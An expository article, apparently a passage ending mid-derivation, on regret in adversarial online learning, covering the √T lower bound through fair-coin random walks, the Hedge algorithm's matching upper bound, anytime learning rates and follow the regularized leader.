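# The √T limit on regret against adversarial payoffs, and the environments in which a learner can do better

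## Regret and the adversarial model

Online learning studies a learner who makes repeated decisions and, after each one, sees the payoff of every option. In the adversarial model, the only assumption about the payoffs is that they are bounded. The learner cannot guarantee a high total payoff, because every payoff might be zero, but it can guarantee a total close to that of the best single option over the same rounds. The learner's regret is the amount by which it falls short of that option. Over T rounds, the best regret guarantee that holds for every sequence of payoffs is of order √T, and any better guarantee requires some restriction on the environment.

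*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) gives a standard illustration. Each morning a learner hears several weather forecasters and must say how likely rain is, and in the evening everyone gets a score. If the weather is pure noise, neither the learner nor the forecasters do better than guessing. The hard sequences have a pattern that one forecaster has caught, because the learner must then find out quickly which forecaster to copy.

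### The game and the measure

The learner has N actions and plays T rounds. In round t:

1. The learner picks a mixed strategy x_t, a list of N probabilities that sum to one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex.
2. The environment picks a payoff vector u_t, with one number in [0,1] for each action. It does not see which action the learner is about to draw.
3. The learner draws an action from x_t and receives its payoff, which in expectation is the inner product ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ = Σ_i u_t(i) x_t(i).
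4. The learner sees all of u_t, including the payoffs of the actions it did not play.

The last step is the full-information assumption. Under bandit feedback the learner would see only the payoff of the action it played.

Regret is the total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the learner's total expected payoff:

R_T = max over x of Σ_t ⟨u_t, x − x_t⟩.

The maximum runs over all mixed strategies, but the sum is linear in x, so some single action always attains it. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, reaches this benchmark from statistics. If the data came from a fixed distribution, the natural standard would be the one choice that is best on average, and regret uses the same standard without assuming a distribution. A stricter standard, the best action in each round, is unattainable. If a fair coin decides in every round which of two actions pays 1 and which pays 0, any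 learner's expected total payoff is T/2, while the best action in each round would yield a total of T.

A learner plays a four-round game with actions A and B. It gives each action probability 1/2 when their total past payoffs are equal, and otherwise gives probability 3/4 to the one with the higher total.

| Round | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Probability of A | Learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
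| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | | 2 |

Action A earns 3 and the learner earns 2 in expectation, so regret is 1. Regret can also be negative. A learner that happened to play A, B, A, A would have earned 4, one more than the best fixed action.

Average regret, R_T/T, is usually what matters. It is the amount per round by which the learner falls short. An algorithm has "no regret", a slightly misleading term, if this average has a limit of at most zero whatever the payoffs. Regret of order √T qualifies, because √T/T = 1/√T. With regret of exactly √T, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. With regret of ln T, the total after 10,000 rounds is about 9.2 and the average is below 0.001. Reducing the average to ε takes 1/ε² rounds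 in the √T case but only about (1/ε) ln(1/ε) in the logarithmic case, so it is useful to know when a learner can achieve the faster rate.

### What the adversary may know

The source of the payoffs is usually called "the adversary", though *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) points out that it need not be malicious and may draw payoffs from a distribution. The name reflects the requirement that the bound hold even if the source is hostile.

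The adversary can be oblivious or adaptive. Kandasamy's *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning* defines an oblivious adversary as one that fixes the whole sequence u_1, …, u_T before play starts, possibly with full knowledge of the learner's algorithm. An adaptive adversary chooses u_t after seeing the actions the learner drew in earlier rounds.

With full information, an adaptive adversary gains little over an oblivious one. Suppose that x_t depends only on the past payoff vectors, and that a regret bound holds for every sequence of them. The bound on Σ⟨u_t, x − x_t⟩ then holds against an adaptive adversary too, because the payoffs it chooses form one of those sequences. The learner's random draws move the realized total away from the expected one by at most order √(T log(1/δ)), with probability 1 − δ. The learner must draw afresh each round. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral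 Deviation* (2026) studies an algorithm that adds random noise to the past totals and then plays the leader. It shows that with independent noise in every round, a sublinear bound against oblivious adversaries carries over to adaptive ones with high probability. If the learner reused a single noise vector, its past actions would reveal information about its next one.

Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary, because the benchmark adds up what action a would have yielded on payoffs that the environment chose in response to the learner's actual play. If the learner had played a throughout, the environment might have chosen different payoffs. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which the environment reacts only to the first move. The learner plays some action y in round 1 with probability p > 0. If it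 plays y, every action yields 0 in all later rounds; otherwise, every action yields 1 in those rounds. All actions have the same payoff within any one round, so regret is zero, but the learner's expected total payoff is p(T − 1) lower than if it had always played a particular action other than y.

Arora and colleagues call this second shortfall policy regret. No algorithm can keep it sublinear against every adaptive adversary, because some action always has p of at least 1/N. They do prove a guarantee for environments whose response depends only on the learner's last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds, so most payoffs in the block don't depend on what it played before the block. An algorithm with regret of order √T then has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Ordinary regret is still the common measure, and Kandasamy points to learning in games as a setting where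 it makes sense against opponents who react.

### Why the learner must randomize

Suppose the learner picks its action by a deterministic rule. An adversary that knows the rule can compute the next action, give it payoff 0 and give every other action payoff 1. The learner earns nothing in T rounds. The payoffs of all N actions add up to (N − 1)T, so the best action earns at least (1 − 1/N)T, and regret is at least T/2. An oblivious adversary can do the same, because it can simulate the whole game in advance when the rule is deterministic.

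A mixed strategy blocks this attack. The adversary may know x_t exactly and still not know the draw. With two actions and an even split, the payoffs (1,0) and (0,1) both give the learner 1/2. (If the environment could see the draw before choosing u_t, randomizing would be useless.)

Perhaps the most natural deterministic rule is follow the leader, which plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. It fails badly even on a simple fixed sequence, so an adversary doesn't need to simulate it. Kandasamy gives a sequence for two actions that, converted from losses to payoffs, starts with (0.5, 1) and then alternates between (1, 0) in even rounds and (0, 1) in odd rounds. After round 1, the second action leads by half a point. Round 2 gives a payoff only to the first action, which then leads by half a point, and the lead continues to switch every round. From round 2 on, follow the leader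 therefore always chooses the action that earns nothing. It earns at most 1 in total, while the better fixed action earns at least T/2, so its regret is at least T/2 − 1.

A learner that split its probability evenly in every round of this sequence would have regret of 1/4. But an even split doesn't work in general, because its regret is T/2 if one action pays 1 and the other pays 0 in every round.

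An old lemma, which Orabona credits to the statistician James Hannan, locates the trouble. Let b_t be the leader after round t, with u_t already counted. A learner that could play b_t in round t, one round early, would have regret of at most zero. The proof is by induction. If the claim holds for T − 1 rounds, the early player has earned at least as much in them as b_{T−1}, the best fixed choice for those rounds, and so at least as much as b_T. In round T it plays b_T itself, so it cannot fall behind. Follow the leader plays b_{t−1} in place of b_t, which gives

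R_T ≤ Σ_t ⟨u_t, b_t − b_{t−1}⟩.

So follow the leader risks high regret only when the leader keeps changing. On Kandasamy's sequence, a one-point swing in the lead moves all of the learner's probability from one action to the other every round. The remedy is to shift probability gradually. Li and Tewari (2016), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, call it crucial to smooth the cumulative payoffs before responding to them. (Fictitious play is game theorists' name for follow the leader.) The best-known smoothing method is Hedge, which plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the learning rate times the action's cumulative payoff.

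### From actions to convex sets

The formula for regret does not require x to be a list of probabilities. In online linear optimization, the learner picks a point x_t from any closed, bounded convex set K, receives ⟨u_t, x_t⟩, and is compared with the best fixed point of K. The simplex is one such set. In routing, each coordinate stands for a road and K contains the mixtures of paths from origin to destination, so the learner does not have to treat each of an enormous number of paths as a separate action. Limits on the size of u_t and of K replace the condition that payoffs lie in [0,1].

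The linear problem also covers curved ones. In online convex optimization the learner suffers a convex loss ℓ_t(x_t). (The name is due to Martin Zinkevich in 2003, the setting to Geoffrey Gordon in 1999.) Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction*, set out the reduction in one line. A convex function lies above its tangents. If g_t is the slope of ℓ_t at x_t (a subgradient, where the function has a kink), then for every x in K

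ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(x) ≤ ⟨g_t, x_t − x⟩.

With u_t = −g_t, the right-hand side becomes ⟨u_t, x − x_t⟩, which is one term of the linear regret. Summing over rounds shows that the regret on the convex losses is at most the regret on these linear payoffs. Because u_t depends on x_t, the linear algorithm's guarantee must hold even when the environment reacts to the learner's choices.

The inequality means that the linear version of a convex loss can overstate regret but cannot understate it. For the squared loss (x − y)² with the true number y = 0.5 and a guess of x_t = 0.8, the learner's regret against the comparison point x = 0.5 is 0.09. The slope at 0.8 is 0.6, so the linear version gives a regret of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The excess is (x − x_t)², which comes from the curvature of the loss. An upper bound for linear payoffs therefore also holds for all convex losses, but a lower bound does not carry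 over, and curved losses may be easier.

### Origins

Leonard Savage introduced the idea of measuring a decision by its distance from the best one available in 1951. According to Orabona, John Milnor seems to have suggested the word "regret" that same year, and Savage disliked it as "charged with emotion". Hannan applied the idea to repeated games in 1957. In *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, Perchet (2013) describes the criterion as the difference between the player's average payoff and what the player would have earned on average by repeating the same action in every round. Hannan constructed a strategy without such regret, which plays a smoothed best response to the opponent's past moves in each round.

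Hannan's theorem also follows from an earlier result. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied games whose payoffs are vectors and asked when a player can make the average payoff vector approach a given set. If the set is convex, the player can do this exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, some reply puts the expected payoff vector in the set. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) contains a short derivation of Hannan's theorem from this result. The vector lists the learner's regret against each action, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. If the learner knew the opponent's mixed strategy, playing the best action against it would put the expected regret vector in the target. By Blackwell's theorem, the learner therefore has a strategy that makes its average regret vector approach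 the target without that knowledge.

In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), Hannan recalled that he had not realized that approachability applied and that Blackwell recognized the connection only later. Few people read the 1957 paper closely, which the interviewers attributed partly to its cryptic style and notation. Computer scientists rediscovered the paper's significance in the 1990s.

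Meanwhile, information theorists came to the problem through prediction. In 1965 Thomas Cover considered a forecaster who guesses a sequence of bits and competes with two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1". As Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998) recount in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, Cover proved that the smallest regret the forecaster can guarantee is of order √T. Vovk, and Littlestone and Warmuth, then developed weighted-voting methods for any finite set of advisers, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that with N advisers the smallest regret that can be guaranteed is of order √(T log N).

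### Which assumption buys which rate

*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that algorithms built for the worst case, such as Hedge, typically have regret of order √T even on easy data, where the regret of follow the leader stays bounded. Most real environments lie somewhere between the adversarial model and a precise probabilistic one. Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard to argue that weather data is adversarial, and equally hard to defend a precise probabilistic model of it.

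The worst case behind the √T bound combines unpredictable payoffs, actions that stay close to a tie, a payoff linear in the learner's strategy, and fluctuations that never die down. An environment may lack any one of these, and the open question in each case is whether regret then grows like log T, stops growing, or still grows like √T with a smaller constant.

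## The lower bound: random payoffs that no learner can predict

Suppose a fair coin toss determines the payoffs in each round of a game with two actions. On heads, action A has a payoff of 1 and action B has a payoff of 0, and on tails the payoffs are reversed. Past tosses don't help the learner predict the next one, but after T tosses one action is usually ahead of the other by an amount of order √T, and the regret comes from that lead.

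### Two actions and a fair coin

Before each toss the learner puts probability x_t(A) on A and x_t(B) on B. Its expected payoff is ½x_t(A) + ½x_t(B) = ½, whatever rule it follows, even one that uses the results of earlier rounds. Every learner's expected total payoff over T rounds is therefore T/2.

Write S_T for the number of heads minus the number of tails. This is a random walk, the sum of T independent steps that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Action A earns (T + S_T)/2 and action B earns (T − S_T)/2, so the better of the two earns T/2 + |S_T|/2. Subtracting the learner's T/2 gives

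expected regret = E|S_T| / 2.

With four rounds there are 16 equally likely sequences. Two of them have |S_4| = 4, eight have |S_4| = 2, and six have S_4 = 0, so the mean of |S_4| is 1.5 and expected regret is half that, 0.75. For large T, the central limit theorem makes S_T/√T nearly a standard normal variable, whose mean absolute value is √(2/π). Expected regret is then about √(T/(2π)), which is 3.99 at T = 100 (the exact value is 3.98) and 39.9 at T = 10,000.

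The order of magnitude doesn't need the central limit theorem. Compare how the higher of the two totals grows with how the learner's expected total grows:

- If the two actions are level before a round, the higher total is certain to rise by 1, because one of the actions must win the toss. The learner expects 1/2.
- If one action leads, its total rises by 1 with probability 1/2, which is just what the learner expects to gain. (The trailing action can at most draw level.)

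So expected regret grows only in rounds that start level, by 1/2 each time. Its total is half the expected number of such rounds, which we still need to calculate.

Ties can occur only before rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on. Let p_k be the probability that the actions are level after 2k tosses, so that p_0 = 1 and p_1 = 1/2. Since p_k is the binomial coefficient "2k choose k" divided by 4^k, each value follows from the last by p_k = p_{k−1} × (2k − 1)/(2k). From this,

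k·p_k² / ((k − 1)·p_{k−1}²) = (2k − 1)² / (4k(k − 1)) > 1 for k ≥ 2.

The quantity k·p_k² therefore never falls below its first value, 1/4, and p_k is at least 1/(2√k). That in turn is at least √(k+1) − √k. If m + 1 is the number of odd rounds up to T, the sum telescopes:

E|S_T| = 1 + p_1 + … + p_m ≥ 1 + (√(m+1) − 1) = √(m+1) ≥ √(T/2).

The variances of the T steps add up to T, which gives the upper bound E|S_T| ≤ √(E[S_T²]) = √T. Expected regret is therefore between √(T/8) ≈ 0.35√T and 0.5√T for every T, consistent with the limiting value of 0.40√T.

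Ties become rarer as the game goes on. About 8 of the first 100 rounds start with a tie, and about 80 of the first 10,000. Those few rounds are enough to produce regret of order √T. With two actions, no other adversary can force more regret, because *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives an algorithm whose worst-case regret is half the expected number of times that such a random walk passes through zero. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) also uses random walks to calculate the regret that particular adversaries cause with three and four actions.

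### From random payoffs to one bad sequence

The calculation so far gives the average regret over coin sequences, but regret in the adversarial model is measured on the worst one. Any given learner has an expected regret on each of the 2^T possible sequences, averaged only over the learner's own random draws. The mean of these 2^T numbers is E|S_T|/2. They cannot all be below their mean, so the learner's expected regret is at least E|S_T|/2 on at least one sequence.

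Two rounds are enough to show this. The table gives the regret of four learners that split their probability evenly in round 1 and put different amounts on the leader in round 2.

| Tosses | 1/2 on the leader | 3/4 on the leader | All on the leader | 1/4 on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
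| Tails, tails | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A learner can lower its regret on some sequences only by raising it on others, because the average over all sequences is the same for every learner. The last learner beats the best fixed action whenever the tosses alternate, but its regret is higher when they repeat.

The bad sequence is a fixed list of zeros and ones, so even an oblivious adversary can use it. Dekel and Menon (2014), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds*, point out that the argument still holds if the learner knows T in advance. Knowing that the coin is fair doesn't help the learner either. The adversary can force high regret on average without knowing anything about the learner, simply by tossing the coin. It needs to know the algorithm only if it is to pick out the bad sequence itself. According to Dekel and Menon, finding that sequence is computationally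 difficult, though it is easy to check how an algorithm performs on a given one.

Random payoffs might look like a weak weapon for an adversary that could react to x_t. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, prove that they are as strong as any other. For linear payoffs on a closed, bounded convex set, their theorem states that minimax regret equals the largest value, over all random processes that could generate the payoffs, of

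E[ max over x of Σ_t ⟨u_t, x⟩ ] − E[ Σ_t max over x of ⟨E[u_t | past], x⟩ ].

The second term is what a learner would earn if it knew the process and played the best response to it in every round. With the fair coin this is T/2. The adversary does well with a process in which the past makes no action look attractive for the next round, but the total over all rounds still strongly favours some action. The draws need not be independent, and in some games the best process for the adversary uses dependent draws.

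One might object that the fair coin is an unfair test. Neither action has a higher mean, so the learner has made no mistake, and the benchmark scores higher only because its action is chosen after the tosses. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, notes that the benchmark is the best of several tries, one for each action, while the algorithm gets a single try. For random payoffs, he considers it more reasonable to compare the learner with the action that has the highest mean.

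The √T bound still holds under that change of benchmark if the adversary may choose the means. In Dekel and Menon's construction, a hidden coin toss before the game decides which of two actions is better, by an average of ε = 1/√T per round. They add normally distributed noise to the payoffs, but drawing the payoffs from a slightly biased coin works as well. Finding out which action is better takes about 1/ε² = T rounds. Until then the learner picks the worse one much of the time, losing ε each time, so its regret over T rounds is of order √T.

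With T = 10,000, the difference in means is 0.01. After the last round, the better action's lead has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the worse action is still ahead roughly 16% of the time. Following the leader is the learner's best strategy here, and it still ends about 26 short of the better action's expected total. The construction needs the difference to shrink as T grows, because a learner facing a fixed difference would eventually recognize the better action and stop falling behind it.

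### More actions

With N actions the adversary tosses a separate fair coin for each action in each round. The learner again expects T/2. Action i earns T/2 + Z_i/2, where Z_1, …, Z_N are independent random walks of T steps, and so

expected regret = ½ E[max_i Z_i].

The more walks there are, the further the luckiest one goes. For any s > 0,

exp(s·E[max_i Z_i]) ≤ E[exp(s·max_i Z_i)] ≤ Σ_i E[exp(s·Z_i)] ≤ N·exp(s²T/2).

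Taking logarithms gives E[max_i Z_i] ≤ (ln N)/s + sT/2, and the choice s = √(2 ln N / T) turns this into √(2T ln N). That is also about how far the luckiest walk really gets. A single walk ends above a√T with probability of roughly exp(−a²/2), so one walk out of N is likely to manage it as long as N·exp(−a²/2) is not much below 1, which allows a to be nearly √(2 ln N). If T goes to infinity first and N afterwards, the ratio of E[max_i Z_i] to √(2T ln N) tends to 1, and regret approaches √((T/2) ln N). (Seldin prints the two limits in the opposite order. With T fixed and N growing, the ratio would go to zero.)

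The limit is a poor guide when N is small. For T = 10,000, the normal approximation to the walks gives these values:

| Actions N | Expected regret with independent coins | √((T/2) ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59 |
| 10 | 77 | 107 |
| 100 | 125 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 |

With two actions, flipping an independent coin for each action forces less regret than the 39.9 forced by the single coin. In half the rounds, both actions get the same payoff, so those rounds add nothing to the regret.

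A limit says nothing definite about any particular T and N. Orabona and Pál (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*, supply a finite version. If T ≥ 7 and 2 ≤ N ≤ exp(T/3), then for every algorithm there is a sequence of payoffs in {0,1} on which

R_T ≥ (√T/2) · [ c · (√(2 ln N − 2 ln ln N) − 1) − 1 ].

The factor c is (1 − exp(−√(ln N)/(3.1√(2π)))) / √ψ, where ψ is a correction between 1 and 1.39 that approaches 1 when T is large compared with ln N. The proof gives a lower bound on the probability that a single walk goes far, and then on the probability that at least one of N walks does. As both T and N grow, the constant in the bound approaches that of √((T/2) ln N).

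The theorem has limited practical use because c grows slowly with N. At N = 27,000, c is only about 0.34, and for smaller N the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality holds trivially. The theorem is valuable because it gives the correct leading constant with explicit error terms.

A cruder adversary gives a bound that is useful for every N. Suppose N = 2^k and label the actions with the strings of k bits. Divide the game into k blocks of T/k rounds. In block j, a single fair coin decides in each round whether the actions with a 0 in position j receive the payoff, or those with a 1. The learner expects T/2 as before. Some action has the luckier bit in every position, and so it collects the lead from every block. By the two-action bound each block contributes at least √(T/(8k)) to the expected regret, and the k blocks together contribute

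k·√(T/(8k)) = √(T·log₂N / 8).

With 1,024 actions and 10,000 rounds, this guarantees regret of at least 111, while Orabona and Pál's inequality still gives a negative lower bound. If N is not a power of two, the adversary can give the extra actions a payoff of 0 in every round.

In the same construction with N = 2^T, each block is one round long and every possible string of tosses has its own action. One of these actions is right in all T rounds, while the learner is right in half of them on average, so expected regret is T/2. With 20 rounds, this takes only about a million actions. The formula √((T/2) ln N) no longer gives the regret against the coin adversary at this size, because its value is about 0.59T and fair coins cannot produce an average regret above T/2. A theorem for finite T also needs some cap on N, because a walk of T steps cannot go beyond T, but √(2T ln N) does once N exceeds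 exp(T/2).

Competing with 2^T such actions amounts to competing with the best choice in each separate round. Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* shows that an adversary can force a shortfall of at least T(1 − 1/N) against that benchmark. In each round, the adversary pays 1 to whichever of the N original actions the learner is least likely to choose and 0 to the rest. A learner can have small average regret only if T is much larger than ln N.

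### The unit ball

In the two-action game, the adversary loses some regret whenever a coin flip reduces one action's lead over the other. The adversary can avoid this loss if the learner chooses from a ball.

In each round t, the learner picks a point x_t of length at most 1, the adversary answers with a vector u_t of length at most 1, and the payoff is ⟨u_t, x_t⟩, which may now be negative. Let U_t = u_1 + … + u_t. The best fixed point in hindsight is the unit vector in the direction of U_T, and its total payoff is the length of U_T. In *Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games*, Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues have the adversary play a unit vector perpendicular to both x_t and U_{t−1} in each round. Such a vector always exists in three or more dimensions.

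The first condition makes the learner's payoff zero in every round. By the second condition and Pythagoras's theorem, ‖U_t‖² = ‖U_{t−1}‖² + 1, so the running sum has length √T after T rounds. The best fixed point earns a total equal to that length, so regret is exactly √T, without any randomness. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, the learner earns 0 and the best fixed point earns 100. Abernethy and colleagues also find a strategy for the learner whose regret never exceeds √T, so √T is the exact minimax regret for the ball.

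This adversary looks at x_t before it moves. A random variant can move without seeing x_t. It picks a direction perpendicular to the running sum and chooses the sign by a fair coin toss, so the learner's expected payoff is zero wherever x_t lies, and the sum still grows to length √T. It needs only two dimensions. In their paper on duality, Abernethy and colleagues compare this process with independent tosses along a fixed line, where the adversary plays z or −z with equal probability. Those tosses produce a sum of expected length E|S_T|, or about √(2T/π) ≈ 0.80√T, because some steps cancel others. Here, a process in which each draw depends on the earlier ones beats independent tosses, but only by a constant factor.

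The adversary cannot use this trick with two actions. Regret depends only on the difference between the two payoffs, so the game is one-dimensional and has no perpendicular direction to move in.

### Sequences on which the learner does well

The lower bound means that every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some payoff sequence. No single sequence is bad for all algorithms, because an algorithm that happens to play the best action throughout has zero regret. The bound also doesn't imply that a given algorithm has regret that high on most of the sequences it will face.

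How negative regret can be depends on the algorithm. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi study this in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) for follow the regularized leader (FTRL), which plays the mixed strategy that maximizes past payoff minus a convex penalty Φ. Hedge is the case in which the penalty is the negative entropy divided by the learning rate. If the penalty is the same in every round, FTRL's regret is nonnegative on every payoff sequence, a result they credit to Gofer and Mansour (2016).

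The proof takes a few lines. Let F_t be the maximum over x of ⟨U_t, x⟩ − Φ(x), so that the learner's strategy x_t is the point that attains F_{t−1}. Using x_t as a candidate in the next maximum gives

F_t ≥ ⟨U_t, x_t⟩ − Φ(x_t) = F_{t−1} + ⟨u_t, x_t⟩.

Summing over rounds shows that the learner's total payoff is at most F_T − F_0. Since F_0 = −min Φ and F_T is at most the best fixed action's total payoff minus min Φ, the learner cannot earn more than the best fixed action.

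Guzmán and colleagues apply this floor to fairness, building on work by Blum, Gunasekar and others. Suppose people arrive from several groups, and each available forecaster errs equally often in every group. A decision maker runs a separate copy of Hedge for each group. In each group, the usual regret bound prevents Hedge's error rate from being far above the best forecaster's, and the floor prevents it from being lower. Hedge's error rates in any two groups then differ by at most √(ln N / T₀), where T₀ is the size of the smallest group. An algorithm that could greatly outperform the forecasters in one group would lose this property.

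A learning rate that falls over time allows some negative regret. Guzmán and colleagues show that when Hedge uses a rate of order √((ln N)/t) in round t, its regret on every sequence lies between −½√(T ln N) and √(T ln N). For two actions and payoffs of 0 or 1, they also identify the sequence on which the algorithm's regret is lowest. Only the first action has payoff 1 for almost half the game, then both actions do for two rounds, and then only the second does until the end. The two actions finish with equal total payoffs, and the learner's total is higher by an amount of order √T.

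The gain comes from the falling learning rate. Early on, the rate is high and the learner moves quickly to the first action. When the second action starts to yield payoffs, the first action's lead shrinks back through the same values. The rate is now lower, so at any given lead the learner puts less probability on the first action than it did while the lead was growing. With a constant rate, the two halves would cancel and leave no gain.

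Curved losses permit a much larger gain. In another example from Guzmán and colleagues, a learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is half the squared error. The true number is 0 for the first half of the game and 1 for the second, so the best fixed guess is 0.5. The learner runs FTRL on the tangents of the losses, with an entropy penalty and a decreasing learning rate. It adapts in each half, and its regret is at most −3T/64 plus a term of order √T. Regret measured on the tangents alone could not fall below order −√T, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the curvature of the losses, which the tangents leave out.

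## The matching upper bound and its exact constants

With the right learning rate η, Hedge has regret of at most √((T/2) ln N) on every payoff sequence. The adversary that tosses a separate coin for each action forces almost this much regret when N is large and T is much larger than N. With only a few actions, the two bounds differ substantially, and the exact minimax regret lies between them. Cover found the exact value for two actions in the 1960s, and the value for five actions dates from September 2026.

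### Hedge's guarantee, line by line

Let U_t(i) be the total payoff of action i after t rounds. Hedge gives action i the weight exp(ηU_t(i)), and W_t is the sum of these weights. All totals start at zero, so W_0 = N. The proof bounds ln W_T from above using the learner's total payoff and from below using the best action's total payoff.

Round t multiplies the weight of action i by exp(ηu_t(i)). Since x_t(i) is that action's share of W_{t−1},

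W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_i x_t(i) exp(ηu_t(i)).

The right-hand side is the mean of exp(ηX), where X is the payoff of an action drawn from x_t. Hoeffding's lemma bounds such a mean for any random variable X between 0 and 1:

ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η·E[X] + η²/8.

To see why, we can treat the left-hand side as a function of η. At η = 0 its value is zero and its slope is E[X]. Its second derivative at any η is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, and a variable between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4. Integrating 1/4 twice gives η²/8.

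Here E[X] is the learner's expected payoff ⟨u_t, x_t⟩, so adding up the rounds gives

ln W_T ≤ ln N + η Σ_t ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ + η²T/8.

The sum W_T also includes the weight of the best action, so ln W_T ≥ η·max_i U_T(i). Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by η yields

R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A higher learning rate lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the two are equal and add up to √((T/2) ln N). Seldin leaves this version as an exercise. The proof in the book's main text uses the cruder inequality e^y ≤ 1 + y + y²/2 and gives √(2T ln N), which is twice as large.

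For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.0235. Each of the bound's two terms is then 29.4, so the bound is 58.9. A lead of one point raises the leader's probability from 0.5 to 0.506, and a lead of 100 points raises it to 0.91. The single fair coin forces regret of 39.9 in this game, so the upper bound is 1.48 times the lower one.

The exact learning rate η matters little. If η is c times too high or too low, the bound grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 for c = 2 and about 5 for c = 10.

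### When the learner does not know T

The tuned rate depends on T, but a learner that doesn't know T can divide the game into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds and start a fresh copy of Hedge in each, tuned to that period's length. Within a period, the best action of the whole game earns no more than the best action of that period, so total regret is at most the sum of the regrets in the periods. Each period's bound is √2 times the previous one, so the last few periods account for most of the sum. Seldin bounds the total by √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41 times √((T/2) ln N), whenever the game stops. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) gives the same factor, written as 2 + √2, for applying this conversion to any regret bound of order √T. The method is wasteful because each restart discards everything the learner has learned.

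The alternative is to let the learning rate fall over time, with η_t = 2√((ln N)/t) in round t. The proof needs only one new idea. Define

G_t(η) = (1/η) ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp(ηU_t(i)) ).

This is a kind of average of the totals, and it moves towards the highest one as η rises, so it never falls when η rises. By Hoeffding's lemma, round t increases G at the fixed rate η_t by at most ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ + η_t/8. Switching to the lower rate η_{t+1} can then only reduce G. After the last round, G is at least the best action's total minus (ln N)/η_T. Therefore

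R_T ≤ (ln N)/η_T + (1/8) Σ_t η_t.

Because the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, each of the two terms is at most ½√(T ln N), and regret is at most √(T ln N). This bound is √2 times the one for known T. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bounds are 58.9 when T is known, 83.3 with a falling rate, and 201 with restarts.

When the learning rate varies, the learner must apply the current rate to each action's total past payoff. A program that instead multiplies stored weights by exp(η_t u_t(i)) in each round leaves each payoff scaled by the rate from its own round. According to *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, old payoffs then count for more than recent ones, and the regret bound fails.

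*Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact optimal regret guarantee for two actions when the learner doesn't know T. The best guarantee that holds at every time t is γ√t/2, where γ ≈ 1.307 is a constant from the theory of Brownian motion. At t = 10,000 this guarantee is 65.3, compared with 39.9 for a learner that knows when the game will end.

*Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) reports that, for general N, the falling rate gave the best guarantee then known, and that nobody knew whether a better one existed. A better one does exist for large N. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) cites a new algorithm by Cai and colleagues whose regret at every time t is at most √((t/2) ln N) times 1 + O(√(ln ln N / ln N)). The relative increase in regret from not knowing T therefore vanishes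 as N grows, but slowly. Even for a million actions, √(ln ln N / ln N) is 0.44.

### Other penalties and other sets

The guarantee for Hedge extends to the rest of the FTRL family. The penalty is now ψ(x)/η for a fixed convex function ψ, and F_t is again the maximum over x of ⟨U_t, x⟩ − ψ(x)/η, so x_t attains F_{t−1}. The proof that FTRL's regret is never negative used a lower bound on the growth of F_t, and an upper bound on regret requires an upper bound on that growth.

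Suppose ψ is curved enough that moving a distance r away from the maximizer x_t lowers the old objective by at least r²/(2η). The next choice x_{t+1} lies at some distance r from x_t. At that point the old objective is at most F_{t−1} − r²/(2η), and the new payoff is at most ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ + r‖u_t‖. Hence

F_t ≤ F_{t−1} + ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ + r‖u_t‖ − r²/(2η) ≤ F_{t−1} + ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ + (η/2)‖u_t‖²,

where the last step takes the worst possible r. Summing over rounds, as for Hedge, gives

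R_T ≤ (max ψ − min ψ)/η + (η/2) Σ_t ‖u_t‖².

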